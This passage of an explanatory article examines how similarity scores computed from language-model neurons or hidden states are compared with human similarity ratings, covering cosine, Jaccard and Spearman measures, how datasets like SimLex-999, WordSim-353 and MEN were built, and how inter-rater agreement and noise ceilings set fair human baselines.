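# Checking model-derived concept similarity against human similarity judgements

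## What human similarity judgements are used to check

A human similarity judgement is a person's rating of how alike two concepts are. Most people give cup and mug a high rating and cup and volcano a low one. Psychologists collect such ratings to learn how people organise concepts. Researchers who study neural networks compare the ratings with similarity scores that they compute from numbers inside a network, using the same hundreds or thousands of concept pairs. They often take high agreement as evidence that the numbers they picked out are related to the concepts people have.

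The networks are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned about a concept, such as cats, is somewhere among those numbers without a label, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to find it.

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) searched language models for the units whose activity distinguishes sentences about cats from other sentences, and did the same for many other words. The search technique came from work on steering, in which researchers change the activity of such units to push a model's text towards a subject or away from, say, toxic language. Anyone steering a model this way has a practical reason to check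 whether the search has found the right units.

Looking at what a unit responds to only partly shows what it does, because a label can fit the examples someone looked at and still describe the unit poorly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a set of internal features (patterns of activity that are each supposed to stand for one concept) whose automatically written descriptions contained the word "coffee". All of them responded to at least one fragment of a coffee-related term, so the descriptions were right in a sense. But the features that responded to "cappuccino" did so only at the fragment "app", and only five features responded to "macchiato".

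Similarity offers another way to test a method that finds the units for a concept. The same method can be applied to "cat", "dog" and "daffodil". If the results reflect the concepts, the result for cat should be closer to the result for dog than to the result for daffodil. Nobody knows what the correct set of cat units looks like, but this test only requires knowing how similar the concepts are to one another, which people can judge.

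A single comparison, such as whether cat is nearer to dog than to daffodil, is weak evidence, because a method that produced noise would get it right half the time. The test is stronger when it uses many pairs and checks their full ordering, with cat and dog ranked above cat and horse, cat and horse above cat and daffodil, and so on.

### What there is to compare inside a model

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one is split into several. For example, "app" is a piece of "cappuccino". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, partly by using the lists for other tokens in the text, so the numbers for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

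A tutorial from Northeastern University describes the result as a grid of internal states. The grid has a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell contains a hidden state, which is the network's vector (here, a list of numbers in a fixed order) for that token at that layer. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares the vocabularies of psychology and machine learning, matches hidden states with what psychologists call internal representations.

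Neurons carry out each layer's computation. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is a single number, called the neuron's activation. Neurons are named after brain cells but resemble them only loosely, and the resemblance doesn't matter for this subject.

A researcher can represent "cat" in at least two ways. One uses a whole hidden state, and the other uses only the individual neurons that respond when the text is about cats. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the second. They argue that the distance between two vectors might show that "animal" is closer to "dog" than to "daffodil", but it cannot show whether the model processes "animal" and "dog" with the same parts.

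### Similar, or only related

Similarity is easy to confuse with relatedness, which psychologists also call association. In what follows, similarity means how alike two concepts are in kind, and relatedness means how strongly they are connected in any way. Cup and mug are similar because they are the same kind of thing, with much the same shape and use. Coffee and cup are related because people drink coffee from cups, but they are not similar, since coffee is a drink or a plant and a cup is a manufactured object. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives scalpel and surgeon as another pair that is related but not similar.

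Similarity and relatedness overlap a good deal. Car and bike are both similar and related, while car and petrol are only related. Pairs that are similar but hardly related are much harder to think of. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) suggest camel and dromedary, where one word is so rare that it seldom appears beside the other.

Hill and colleagues also measured how much relatedness and similarity overlap. They used a large collection of word associations, in which volunteers had seen a word and written down the first related word that came to mind. They measured relatedness by the share of volunteers who gave a particular answer, and similarity by the distance between the two words in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The two measures had a high correlation of 0.65. Yet more than a tenth of the pairs, all of them related to some degree,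 scored below 0.25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, including refrigerator and food.

Researchers can ask people to rate either similarity or relatedness, and the answers differ. In WordSim-353, the most popular set of ratings when Hill and colleagues wrote, coffee and cup had a higher score than car and train. A model that correctly treated coffee and cup as very different kinds of thing would score worse on that set, while a model that captured relatedness instead of similarity could score well. Models that learn from text can easily pick up relatedness, because words that occur together are very often related. All the models that Hill and colleagues tested were better at relatedness than at similarity. Those models are old now, but for any model, a high correlation with people's scores means little until one knows which question the people answered.

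### From two concepts to one number

Comparing a model with human similarity judgements requires a rule that turns two of the model's representations into one score. Most work in this area uses one of two rules, one for vectors and the other for sets.

Cosine similarity is the rule for vectors. Think of each vector as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

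cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (|v| × |w|)

where the length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of cosine similarity small enough to work out by hand. They take one short snippet of text for each of a few words and count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" occur nearby. Cherry gets the vector [1, 0, 1], strawberry [0, 0, 2] and digital [0, 1, 0]. For cherry and strawberry, the products of matching entries sum to 2 and the vector lengths are √2 and 2, so the cosine is 2 / (1.41 × 2), or about 0.71. For cherry and digital, every product is zero, so the cosine is also zero.

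The cosine divides by the vectors' lengths because the sum of products grows with the size of the entries, a bias that Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*. If strawberry's snippet had contained "pie" four times instead of twice, the sum would have doubled even though strawberry still occurred with the same words, but the cosine would still be 0.71.

A vector of three counts from one snippet is unreliable. Information, the fourth word in the example, gets [1, 1, 0], and its cosine with cherry is 0.5 only because both snippets contain the word "a". With more text, this kind of chance overlap has less effect. Jurafsky and Martin also give counts from Wikipedia for six context words, which produce a cosine of 0.97 for cherry and strawberry and 0.02 for cherry and digital.

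Word counts alone, without a neural network, place one fruit near another and far from computing terms. Evidence that a method has found concepts inside a model therefore has to go beyond showing that it places cat closer to dog than to daffodil.

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two sets. It is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have between them. In an invented example, a method picks out neurons 4, 9, 17 and 23 for cat, and neurons 9, 17, 23 and 31 for dog. The sets share three neurons and contain five different ones, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the method picks neurons 4, 40, 52 and 66 for daffodil, cat and daffodil share one neuron out of seven, and the score is about 0.14. The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical sets. It depends only on which neurons the method picks and ignores how strongly they respond.

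### Comparing two orderings

Human ratings might run from 0 to 10, cosines from −1 to 1, and Jaccard scores from 0 to 1. Because the scales differ, we can't say whether a Jaccard score of 0.6 is too high for a pair that people rated 5. The Spearman correlation instead measures how closely the model and human scores agree on the order of the pairs. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

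The calculation uses ranks. Number the pairs from most to least similar in each list, take the difference d between the two ranks of every pair, and square it. With n pairs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

If there are ties, the tied pairs share the average of their ranks, and one computes an ordinary correlation coefficient on the ranks instead.

Jurafsky and Martin quote human similarity scores for five word pairs from Hill and colleagues' SimLex-999 dataset. The table lists them beside five made-up model scores.

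| Word pair | Human score | Human rank | Model score (invented) | Model rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanish / disappear | 9.8 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 1 |
| belief / impression | 5.95 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| muscle / bone | 3.65 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 | 0 |
| modest / flexible | 0.98 | 4 | 0.12 | 5 | 1 |
| hole / agreement | 0.3 | 5 | 0.15 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

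The model in this example made two ranking errors, one more serious than the other. It ranked belief and impression above a pair of near-synonyms that people had rated almost four points higher. It also swapped the bottom two pairs, which people had rated less than a point apart. Each swap lowered the Spearman correlation by exactly 0.1, because the correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between ratings. If a list has many pairs with nearly equal ratings, errors that mean very little can therefore lower a model's score considerably.

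A correlation of 0.8 on five pairs is also weak evidence. Five pairs can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of these give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random order would do this well one time in fifteen. Real comparisons use far more pairs. Fedzechkina and colleagues computed their correlation on 1,000 pairs, and a random order of that many gives a correlation within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time.

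With lists of that length, chance can be ruled out as an explanation for the correlation, but it is harder to judge whether the correlation is as high as could be expected. A perfect 1 is out of reach in practice because people disagree about word pairs, and averaging their scores leaves some of that disagreement in the result. Researchers therefore compare the correlation with the agreement among people. Hill and colleagues describe it as common practice in language processing to treat average human performance, or the agreement between raters, as the upper limit for a program.

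*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) continues this practice by plotting the correlations between models and people next to a human–human baseline. In one of its two experiments, the model correlations for sarcasm and Gen Z slang were between 0.55 and 0.75. Without the baseline, these could be seen as either good or mediocre. The baseline was consistently higher, which justifies the paper's conclusion that the models fell short of people.

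The check therefore depends on using the right baseline. For the largest model they tested, Fedzechkina and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between neuron overlap and people's ratings, and give 0.84 as the agreement between humans for reference. The later, published version, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), goes further and describes the match as reaching the level of agreement between humans. However, the two figures may not be comparable. The first relates a model to a consensus score, which combines the judgements of many raters, while "agreement between humans" could mean agreement between two people, between one person and a group, or between two groups.

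## How ratings for word pairs are collected

The usual way of producing a consensus score goes back to 1965, when Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough gave raters 65 slips of paper, each with a pair of nouns on it. As Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims (2013) describe in *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures*, the raters read all the slips, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then scored each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (strongly synonymous). Hill and colleagues put the number of raters at 15. In 1991 George Miller and Walter Charles reused 30 of the pairs, chosen to cover high, intermediate and low similarity. Resnik (1995) reports in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* that 38 undergraduates rated these pairs on the same scale, and the average rating became each pair's score.

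Later datasets are much larger, and their makers changed almost every part of this procedure, including the question raters are asked. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) documents WordSim-353, and *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (Bruni, Tran and Baroni, 2014) explains how MEN was built.

| Dataset | Pairs | Raters | Form of the answer | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
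| Rubenstein and Goodenough | 65, all nouns | 15 | Sort the slips, then score from 0 to 4 | Similarity of meaning |
| Miller and Charles | 30 of those 65 | 38 undergraduates | Score from 0 to 4 | Similarity of meaning |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 13 people for 153 pairs, 16 for the other 200 | Score from 0 to 10 | "Similarity", on a scale labelled in terms of relatedness |
| MEN | 3,000 | Crowd workers, 50 judgements per pair | Choose one of two pairs | Relatedness |
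| SimLex-999 | 999 | 500 crowd workers, about 50 per pair | Slider from 0 to 6 | Similarity as opposed to relatedness |

### Choosing the pairs

Two words picked at random usually have little to do with each other. A random list would consist largely of pairs like "bakery" and "zebra", which got the lowest possible score in MEN, and would be useless for testing finer distinctions. To avoid this, Bruni and colleagues ranked all possible pairs by the cosines a model computed from word counts. They took the top 1,000 pairs, drew another 1,000 from the next 2,000, and drew the rest from everything below.

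This gives a good spread, but a third of the dataset was selected entirely by a text model's scores. A pair that people find closely related but the model scored low could get in only through the last draw, from a pool with many unrelated pairs. MEN also heavily favours words for things one can photograph, because Bruni and colleagues wanted to test models that combine text with images and so used only words that occur as image labels. They ran an automatic measure of abstractness on 1,000 of the pairs and found that 837 consisted of two concrete words.

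To separate similarity from relatedness in SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues took 900 pairs from the roughly 72,000 related pairs in the word-association data described earlier. Its related pairs range from near-synonyms, such as deodorant and antiperspirant, to opposites, such as good and evil. They made the other 99 pairs by shuffling the words and keeping combinations that did not occur in the association data. With so few unrelated pairs, a model can't get a high correlation just by telling related words from unrelated ones.

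SimLex-999 has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. It has no mixed pairs such as white and rabbit, because Hill and colleagues expected people to struggle to compare words from different classes. They included a word only if at least 75% of its uses in a large corpus belonged to one class.

Hill and colleagues also balanced the pairs by concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something one can perceive. Volunteers had previously rated the concreteness of most of the words on a scale from 1 to 7. Hill and colleagues sorted the candidate pairs into four groups, according to whether the first word was concrete (above 4) or abstract, and whether the two words were close together or far apart in concreteness. Each group supplied an equal share of the nouns, the verbs and the adjectives. Without such a rule, lists tend to fill up with concrete nouns, even though 72%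 of the nouns and verbs in the British National Corpus are more abstract than "war".

Still, 222 verb pairs are not many for studying verbs. *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) provides similarity ratings for 3,500 verb pairs. The set covers all the verbs that served as cues in the association data and has at least three examples for every class in VerbNet, a lexicon that groups English verbs. *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022) reports that it contains 827 different verbs, with scores from 0 to 10. *Multi-SimLex* (2020) provides human similarity ratings for 1,888 pairs in each of 12 languages, including Mandarin, Welsh and Kiswahili. Because the pairs match in meaning across languages, its makers could derive 66 further sets, one for every combination of two languages.

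### Wording the instruction

The instruction for WordSim-353 mixes up similarity and relatedness. Raters had to give a "similarity score", but the ends of the scale were labelled "totally unrelated" and "VERY closely related". Coffee and cup, for example, should score low on similarity but high on relatedness. Raters seem to have gone by the labels, since Hill and colleagues quote a score of 6.81 out of 10 for the pair.

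For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues wrote instructions that introduce similarity through synonyms, an idea most people already have, and contrast it with association, without trying to define it. Participants then had to pick the most similar of three pairs, for example bread and butter, bread and toast, and stale and bread. All three pairs are related, but only bread and toast are the same kind of thing. Participants answered more questions of this type before the first verbs and the first adjectives, and Hill and colleagues discarded the answers of the six people who got any of them wrong.

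As a check on the SimLex-999 instructions, 100 new people used them to rate the WordSim-353 pairs. The mean score fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Other researchers had already divided WordSim-353 into two overlapping subsets, one of similar pairs and one of pairs that are related but not similar, with the unrelated pairs in both. The old and new scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 on the similarity subset and just under 0.4 on the relatedness subset. The published scores of the two datasets differ in the same way. Coast and shore get about 9 in both, but clothes and closet get 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999.

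The new raters were also different people using a different form, so the wording may not explain the whole change. Giving new raters the old wording is one way to separate these causes. *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability* (Kliegr and Zamazal) provides WordSim-353 ratings collected under three sets of guidelines, including the original ones given to crowd workers.

Szumlanski and colleagues took Miller and Charles's 30 word pairs, which already had similarity scores, and asked students how closely related the words in each pair were. The similarity and relatedness scales both run from 0 to 4.

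| Word pair | Similarity score | Relatedness score |
|---|---|---|
| car / automobile | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| tool / implement | 2.95 | 2.86 |
| crane / implement | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| journey / car | 1.16 | 3.00 |
| food / rooster | 0.89 | 2.59 |

Journey and car rise from 17th place to 13th, overtaking the near-synonyms tool and implement, while crane and implement drop from 15th to 27th. The two lists still correlate at 0.91 overall, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 in studies that reused pairs from the older lists and asked about similarity again. One of those studies, WordSim-353, includes all 30 pairs and had an ambiguous instruction. The question raters are asked therefore hardly affects the overall correlation on a list made up mostly of near-synonyms and weakly related words, but it matters much more on a list with many pairs like coffee and cup.

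Opposites are hard to rate under any instruction, because there is a case for calling them similar and a case for calling them dissimilar. Smart and dumb, for example, describe the same quality and fit into the same sentences, but have opposite meanings. The WordSim-353 instructions asked raters to count opposites as similar. In SimLex-999, opposites average 1.72, and smart and dumb score 0.60, only slightly more than dirty and narrow at 0.30. A model that places smart close to dumb therefore follows the WordSim-353 instructions but disagrees sharply with the SimLex-999 scores. Kliegr and Zamazal sided with the WordSim-353 rule in the title of their 2018 paper, which begins "Antonyms are similar".

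Hill and colleagues also gave no rule for rating pairs like knife and fork, which belong to the same category. People who compare them with other household objects will find them alike, while people who are thinking about cutlery will notice the differences. Such pairs have an average rating of 4.94 out of 10. Most raters may have found them moderately similar, or raters may have split between the two views.

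### Sorting, scoring and choosing

Rubenstein and Goodenough's slips let a rater compare every pair with every other before writing down a number. This is only practical for short lists, because 65 slips allow 2,080 comparisons and 3,000 slips allow about 4.5 million. Szumlanski and colleagues kept the method by giving each participant only 32 pairs, shown as cards they could move around on a screen.

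Scoring without sorting is much quicker. SimLex-999 participants rated 119 pairs in 8 to 21 minutes. However, they had to remember what they meant by a 4 several screens earlier, and two people who agree about every pair can still give different scores if one avoids the top of the scale. A finer scale may make these problems worse. Szumlanski and colleagues cite an objection to WordSim-353 that people find a 0–10 scale harder to manage than a 0–4 scale.

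Hill and colleagues dealt with drift by showing pairs in groups of six or seven. They repeated the last pair of each group as the first pair of the next, and participants had to give it the same rating again before continuing. Participants also had to move every slider, even if only to return it to 0, so that nobody could skip a pair by accident.

Another remedy is to give raters an example for each number on the scale. *CARD-660* (Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2018) did this for 660 pairs containing rare words. On its scale, car and automobile are a 4, car and truck a 3, car and driver a 2, car and tarmac a 1, and car and sky a 0. The examples show raters what each number is supposed to mean, but the scale combines similarity and relatedness, so car and driver get half the maximum score even though they are not alike.

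The order of the list can also distort ratings, since a moderately similar pair may seem more similar after several unrelated ones. Resnik repeated Miller and Charles's study with ten raters and gave five of them the list in reverse order so that such effects would partly cancel out. Szumlanski and colleagues showed everyone in the same condition the same starting order. Any effect of that order would remain in their averages, though letting raters rearrange the cards probably reduced it.

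For MEN, Bruni and colleagues asked workers to compare word pairs instead of rating them on a scale, reasoning that people naturally judge things by comparison. A worker saw two word pairs and picked the one whose words were more related. The instructions told workers to choose "wheels" and "car" over "dog" and "race", for example, because every car has wheels but not every dog races. If neither pair was closely related, workers still had to pick the better of the two, such as "auction" and "car" over "cup" and "asphalt".

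Each of the 3,000 pairs went through 50 such comparisons, each against a randomly chosen pair from the same list and each decided by a single worker. A pair's score is its number of wins divided by 50. "Fun" and "night" won 20 times, for a score of 0.4, while "beach" and "sand" scored 0.96. Each comparison counted only towards the score of the pair being tested, not that of its random opponent. Bruni and colleagues report that up to 50 people contributed to each score, although Hill and colleagues describe MEN as if one rater had ranked each pair against 50 others.

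Asking workers to compare two pairs avoids differences in how they use a rating scale, and matching the pairs at random prevents a fixed order from favouring particular pairs. But a pair's score depends on the other pairs in the list. If someone added a thousand unrelated pairs to MEN and ran the comparisons again, workers would choose the pair "fun" and "night" more often, even though the two words would be no more related than before.

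The scores are also noisy, because each pair is compared with only 50 of the 2,999 other pairs. A pair that would be chosen over 40% of the others has a standard error of about 0.07, so its score could easily fall anywhere between 0.26 and 0.54. The order of pairs in the middle of the list is therefore uncertain. Many pairs must also tie, because there are only 51 possible scores for 3,000 pairs.

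The MEN dataset took 150,000 comparisons. That is about as many judgements per pair as in SimLex-999, but each one required reading four words and recorded only which pair was chosen. Because every worker saw a different set of comparisons, Bruni and colleagues couldn't compute agreement between raters in the usual way, so two of them rated all 3,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the MEN scores, which suggests that choices and ratings rank the pairs in a broadly similar order. Odd-one-out tasks, in which people pick the item that fits least well with the others, also rely on choices.

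### Finding and screening raters

A small group of people with near-native English rated the word pairs in WordSim-353. The raters for SimLex-999 and MEN came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online tasks for pay. For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues accepted US residents who declared that they were native English speakers and had an approval rate of at least 95% for earlier work. For MEN, Bruni and colleagues asked for native speakers and accepted only people connecting from English-speaking countries.

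A crowdsourcing marketplace supplies hundreds of raters quickly, but some of them will click through the task without reading. Bruni and colleagues mixed in comparisons with a known answer, such as whether telephone and communication are more related than face and locomotive, and rejected workers who got fewer than 70% of these right. The average score was close to 100%. These easy questions help identify careless raters, but not raters who judge similarity instead of relatedness, since they would probably still answer correctly.

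Besides using the check questions about bread and toast, Hill and colleagues screened raters by how well they agreed with the others. They excluded anyone whose average correlation with the other raters was more than one standard deviation below the mean. They also excluded the 10% of raters whose removal most increased agreement. Together, the check questions and these two rules removed 99 of the 500 raters and left at least 36 for every pair.

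Some of the 99 were surely careless. But the second rule removes a tenth of the raters even if all of them are careful, and both rules also penalize people who read the question carefully but have unusual opinions. Agreement computed after such screening will be higher than agreement among all participants. Szumlanski and colleagues instead used a fixed limit. They dropped people whose ratings were more than two standard deviations from the mean on over 10% of the pairs, leaving each person's own ratings out of the mean when checking them. This removed 19 of 92 participants.

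Even attentive raters may not know a word. Pilehvar and colleagues found many examples in the Stanford Rare Word dataset. Up to ten crowd workers rated each of its 2,034 pairs after saying they knew the word. A submariner is a kind of bluejacket, or navy sailor, but the pair scored 0.43 out of 10. Tricolour and flag scored 5.80, while tricolor and flag, with the American spelling, scored 0.71.

For CARD-660, Pilehvar and colleagues used eight raters with graduate training in computational linguistics or a related field, and told them to look up all the common meanings of a word. Raters had to recheck any pair they had scored a point or more away from the average of the other seven, which was 13.8% of the pairs per rater on average. Most of the disagreements came from misread words, meanings the rater hadn't known, or missing answers, so rechecking corrected mistakes. Rechecking also showed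 raters where they differed from the group, so their final scores are not fully independent.

Common words can also be ambiguous. Miller and Charles's list pairs crane with bird and also with implement. The raters saw no surrounding sentence, so they had to infer which crane was meant from the other word. The middling rating of 1.68 for crane and implement may average the ratings of people who thought of the machine and people who thought of the bird. Hill and colleagues, who also left out context, argue that the other word is usually enough to make the meaning clear, and that presenting nouns, verbs and adjectives separately removes some of the remaining ambiguity.

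### Combining the answers

WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 use the mean rating as the consensus score. If everyone rates every pair, a generous rater who adds a point to each one doesn't change the ranking. But if different groups rate different pairs, the pairs rated by the more generous group move up the combined list. WordSim-353 has this weakness because Gabrilovich's combined file joins two lists, one rated by 13 people and the other by 16, without adjusting the scores.

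SimLex-999 is more exposed to differences in how people use the scale, because Hill and colleagues divided it into ten parts and each participant rated only one. To correct for this, they included the same 20 pairs in every part and compared each person's mean rating on those pairs with the overall mean. For 32 people, the difference was more than one point on the scale from 0 to 6. They moved all of these people's ratings one point towards the rest, except where a rating was already at the end of the scale. This corrects for people who are generous or strict, but not for someone who gives every pair a 2, 3 or 4. That person's mean looks normal, but their ratings influence the final order less than those of people who use the whole scale.

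The last step was to rescale the mean ratings from 0–6 to 0–10 for comparison with other datasets, which doesn't change the order of the pairs. A pair that everyone rated 3 ends up at 5, and so does a pair that half the raters scored 0 and the other half scored 6. Telling these cases apart requires the individual ratings, which Gabrilovich's files include for WordSim-353, with each person's scores in a separate column.

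## How well people agree, and which figure a model should be compared with

People who rate the same word pairs never agree completely. Papers usually report their agreement as one number, called "inter-annotator agreement" or "human agreement", but these names cover several different quantities, and a model can seem better or worse than people depending on which one is used. The project page for SimLex-999 lists a model that correlated with the consensus scores at 0.76. That is higher than the average correlation between two individual raters (0.67), slightly lower than the correlation between one rater and the average of all the others (0.78), and well below what a perfect model could have reached (about 0.99).

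Pairwise agreement is the Spearman correlation between two individuals' ratings of the same list, averaged over all such pairs of people. Here it is 0.67.

Rater-to-group agreement is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The published figure, here 0.78, is the average of that correlation across all raters.

If Hill and colleagues had collected SimLex-999 a second time, with the same number of new raters, the correlation between the old and new consensus scores would be the reliability of those scores. Papers on word-pair datasets rarely report this figure, though it determines the noise ceiling, which is where the 0.99 comes from.

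### The published figures

| Dataset | Pairwise | Rater-to-group |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.84, later corrected to 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Multi-SimLex, English nouns | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Multi-SimLex, English adjectives | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ViSim-400 (Vietnamese) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Stanford Rare Word | about 0.40 | none given |
| CARD-660, before rechecking | 0.81 | 0.88 |
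| CARD-660, after rechecking | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The ViSim-400 figures come from *Introducing two Vietnamese Datasets for Evaluating Semantic Models of (Dis-)Similarity and Relatedness* (2018). Pairwise agreement in other languages is mostly in the same range as in English. *Multi-SimLex* reports values from 0.53 for Russian to 0.73 for Yue Chinese across its 12 languages. *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish dataset, reports 0.67 for similarity and 0.73 for relatedness.

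MEN is missing from the table because its comparisons don't allow either calculation. Hill and colleagues also quote a Pearson correlation of 0.85 for Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs. They call it inter-annotator agreement but don't say how it was computed.

Agreement depends on the words as well as the raters. In SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues found pairwise agreement of 0.79 for adjectives, 0.72 for verbs and 0.61 for nouns. They suspect that adjectives are easier because many of the pairs lie on a single scale, such as freezing, cold, warm and hot. Agreement was also higher for abstract words (0.70) than for concrete ones (0.61), the opposite of what they had expected.

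Agreement also depends on how widely the pairs range in similarity. A correlation measures disagreement relative to the differences between pairs, so a list of pairs that differ little in similarity produces low agreement even if the raters are no worse than elsewhere. This probably explains much of the low figure for the Stanford Rare Word dataset. Pilehvar and colleagues found that, on a scale from 0 to 10, raters' scores for the same pair had an average variance of 6.34 for Stanford Rare Word and 5.64 for SimVerb-3500, which is not a big difference. But all the Stanford pairs are linked in WordNet, and about 72% of them have scores in the upper half of the scale. If the pairs had been as varied as those in SimVerb-3500, the same amount of disagreement would have produced a pairwise agreement of nearly 0.6 instead of 0.4.

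That calculation is rough, and the 0.40 is also an estimate, because the published file doesn't show which person gave which score. Pilehvar and colleagues built CARD-660 in response, and it improved on both counts. They chose pairs from across the whole scale, and their expert raters' scores had an average variance of only 1.47.

### From two raters to many

Pairwise agreement and the number of raters are enough to calculate the other figures. Suppose that a person's rating of a word pair is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part unique to that person. Suppose also that, once each person's ratings are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the shared part is equally large in everyone's ratings and the individual parts are unrelated to one another. Two people's ratings then correlate only because of the shared part. If the correlation is r, the shared part has a variance of r and the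 individual part 1 − r.

Now average the ratings of k people. The shared part stays the same, but the individual parts partly cancel out, and their average has a variance of only (1 − r)/k. The variance of the mean rating is therefore

r + (1 − r)/k = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The reliability is the fraction of this variance that comes from the shared part:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect model would reproduce the shared part exactly. To get its correlation with the mean ratings, divide their covariance, which is r, by the standard deviations of the shared part and of the mean. The result is the square root of the reliability:

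noise ceiling = √( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) ).

Another person, who is not one of the k raters, also has a covariance of r with their mean. But this person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, while the perfect model's scores have a standard deviation of √r. So

rater-to-group agreement = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the noise ceiling multiplied by √r. One person's ratings always contain an individual part that a perfect model lacks, and this part lowers their correlation with the group. The next table shows the effect of increasing the group size when the pairwise agreement is 0.67.

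| Raters in the group | One more rater against the group | Noise ceiling for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

With more raters, the noise ceiling approaches 1, but rater-to-group agreement can never exceed 0.82, the square root of the pairwise agreement of 0.67. A model can exceed pairwise agreement even when the group is a single rater, because a perfect model would correlate with that person at 0.82.

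This algebra is for Pearson correlations, which measure how close two lists of numbers come to a straight-line relationship. It is only approximate for Spearman correlations, because the ranks of a rating's two parts do not add up to the rank of the rating. Pilehvar and colleagues report both kinds of correlation for the eight CARD-660 raters, which gives an idea of the error. Before rechecking, the pairwise Pearson correlation was 0.802. From this, the formula for one rater against seven others gives 0.880, which matches the published value. From the pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.806, it gives 0.883, while the published value is 0.879.

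### The ceiling for SimLex-999

At least 36 people rated each pair in SimLex-999. With r = 0.67 and k = 36, the reliability is 24.12 / 24.45, or 0.987, and the noise ceiling is 0.993. A model's correlation with the consensus scores could therefore come very close to 1.

Scoring above 0.67 or 0.78 therefore doesn't show that a model is superhuman. Both figures are low because they involve individual raters. The 0.67 is the correlation between two individuals, and the 0.78 is the correlation between one individual and the consensus. A model that scores above 0.78 predicts the consensus better than a typical individual rater does, which is a real but modest achievement. By the same algebra, the average of two people would correlate with the consensus at about 0.89, and the average of five at about 0.95.

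The formula gives 0.81 for one rater against 35 others, somewhat more than the reported 0.78. The gap is larger than the one for CARD-660, so the use of ranks may not explain all of it. Raw averages also give more weight to people who use the whole scale, which the derivation leaves out. The two published figures may also come from different sets of raters, for example before and after the exclusions. Pilehvar and colleagues note that the individual scores for SimLex-999 are not public, so outsiders can't check these explanations.

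The noise ceiling hardly depends on the answer. A pairwise agreement of 0.62 would give a rater-to-group agreement of 0.78, and the ceiling would still be 0.99. The ceiling would also change little if screening had inflated agreement by removing people who disagreed with the rest. Even if the pairwise agreement among all participants was only 0.5, the ceiling for 36 of them would be about 0.99.

Pairwise agreement is still a useful comparison when one correlates the model with each rater separately and averages the results, because both figures then describe agreement with a single person. For the SimLex-999 model that scored 0.76 on the consensus, this average would be about 0.63, as long as the model's errors are unrelated to how each rater departs from the consensus. The model would then agree with individual raters slightly less than they agree with each other, at 0.67. It appeared to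 beat that pairwise figure only because its 0.76 came from averaged ratings.

A model that matches rater-to-group agreement when scored on the consensus will also match pairwise agreement when scored on individuals, so the two fair comparisons have the same break-even point. Some dataset makers have recognised that one rater's agreement with the group is the closer parallel to a model's score. The SimLex-999 page says that its rater-to-group figure, 0.78, may be the fairer comparison, and *Word Similarity Datasets for Thai* (2019) uses this kind of figure as its human-level baseline. The ViSim-400 paper calls it a more appropriate "upper bound" than pairwise agreement. It is a good baseline for human performance, though a model can exceed it.

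### Models that passed the human figure

The same formulas work for other datasets. The last column of this table shows the best model results mentioned in the dataset papers and on the SimLex-999 page. These results are all old and serve only to show how the choice of human figure changes the conclusion.

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Pairwise | Rater-to-group (calculated) | Noise ceiling (calculated) | Best model |
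|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 13 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| SimLex-999 | 36 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
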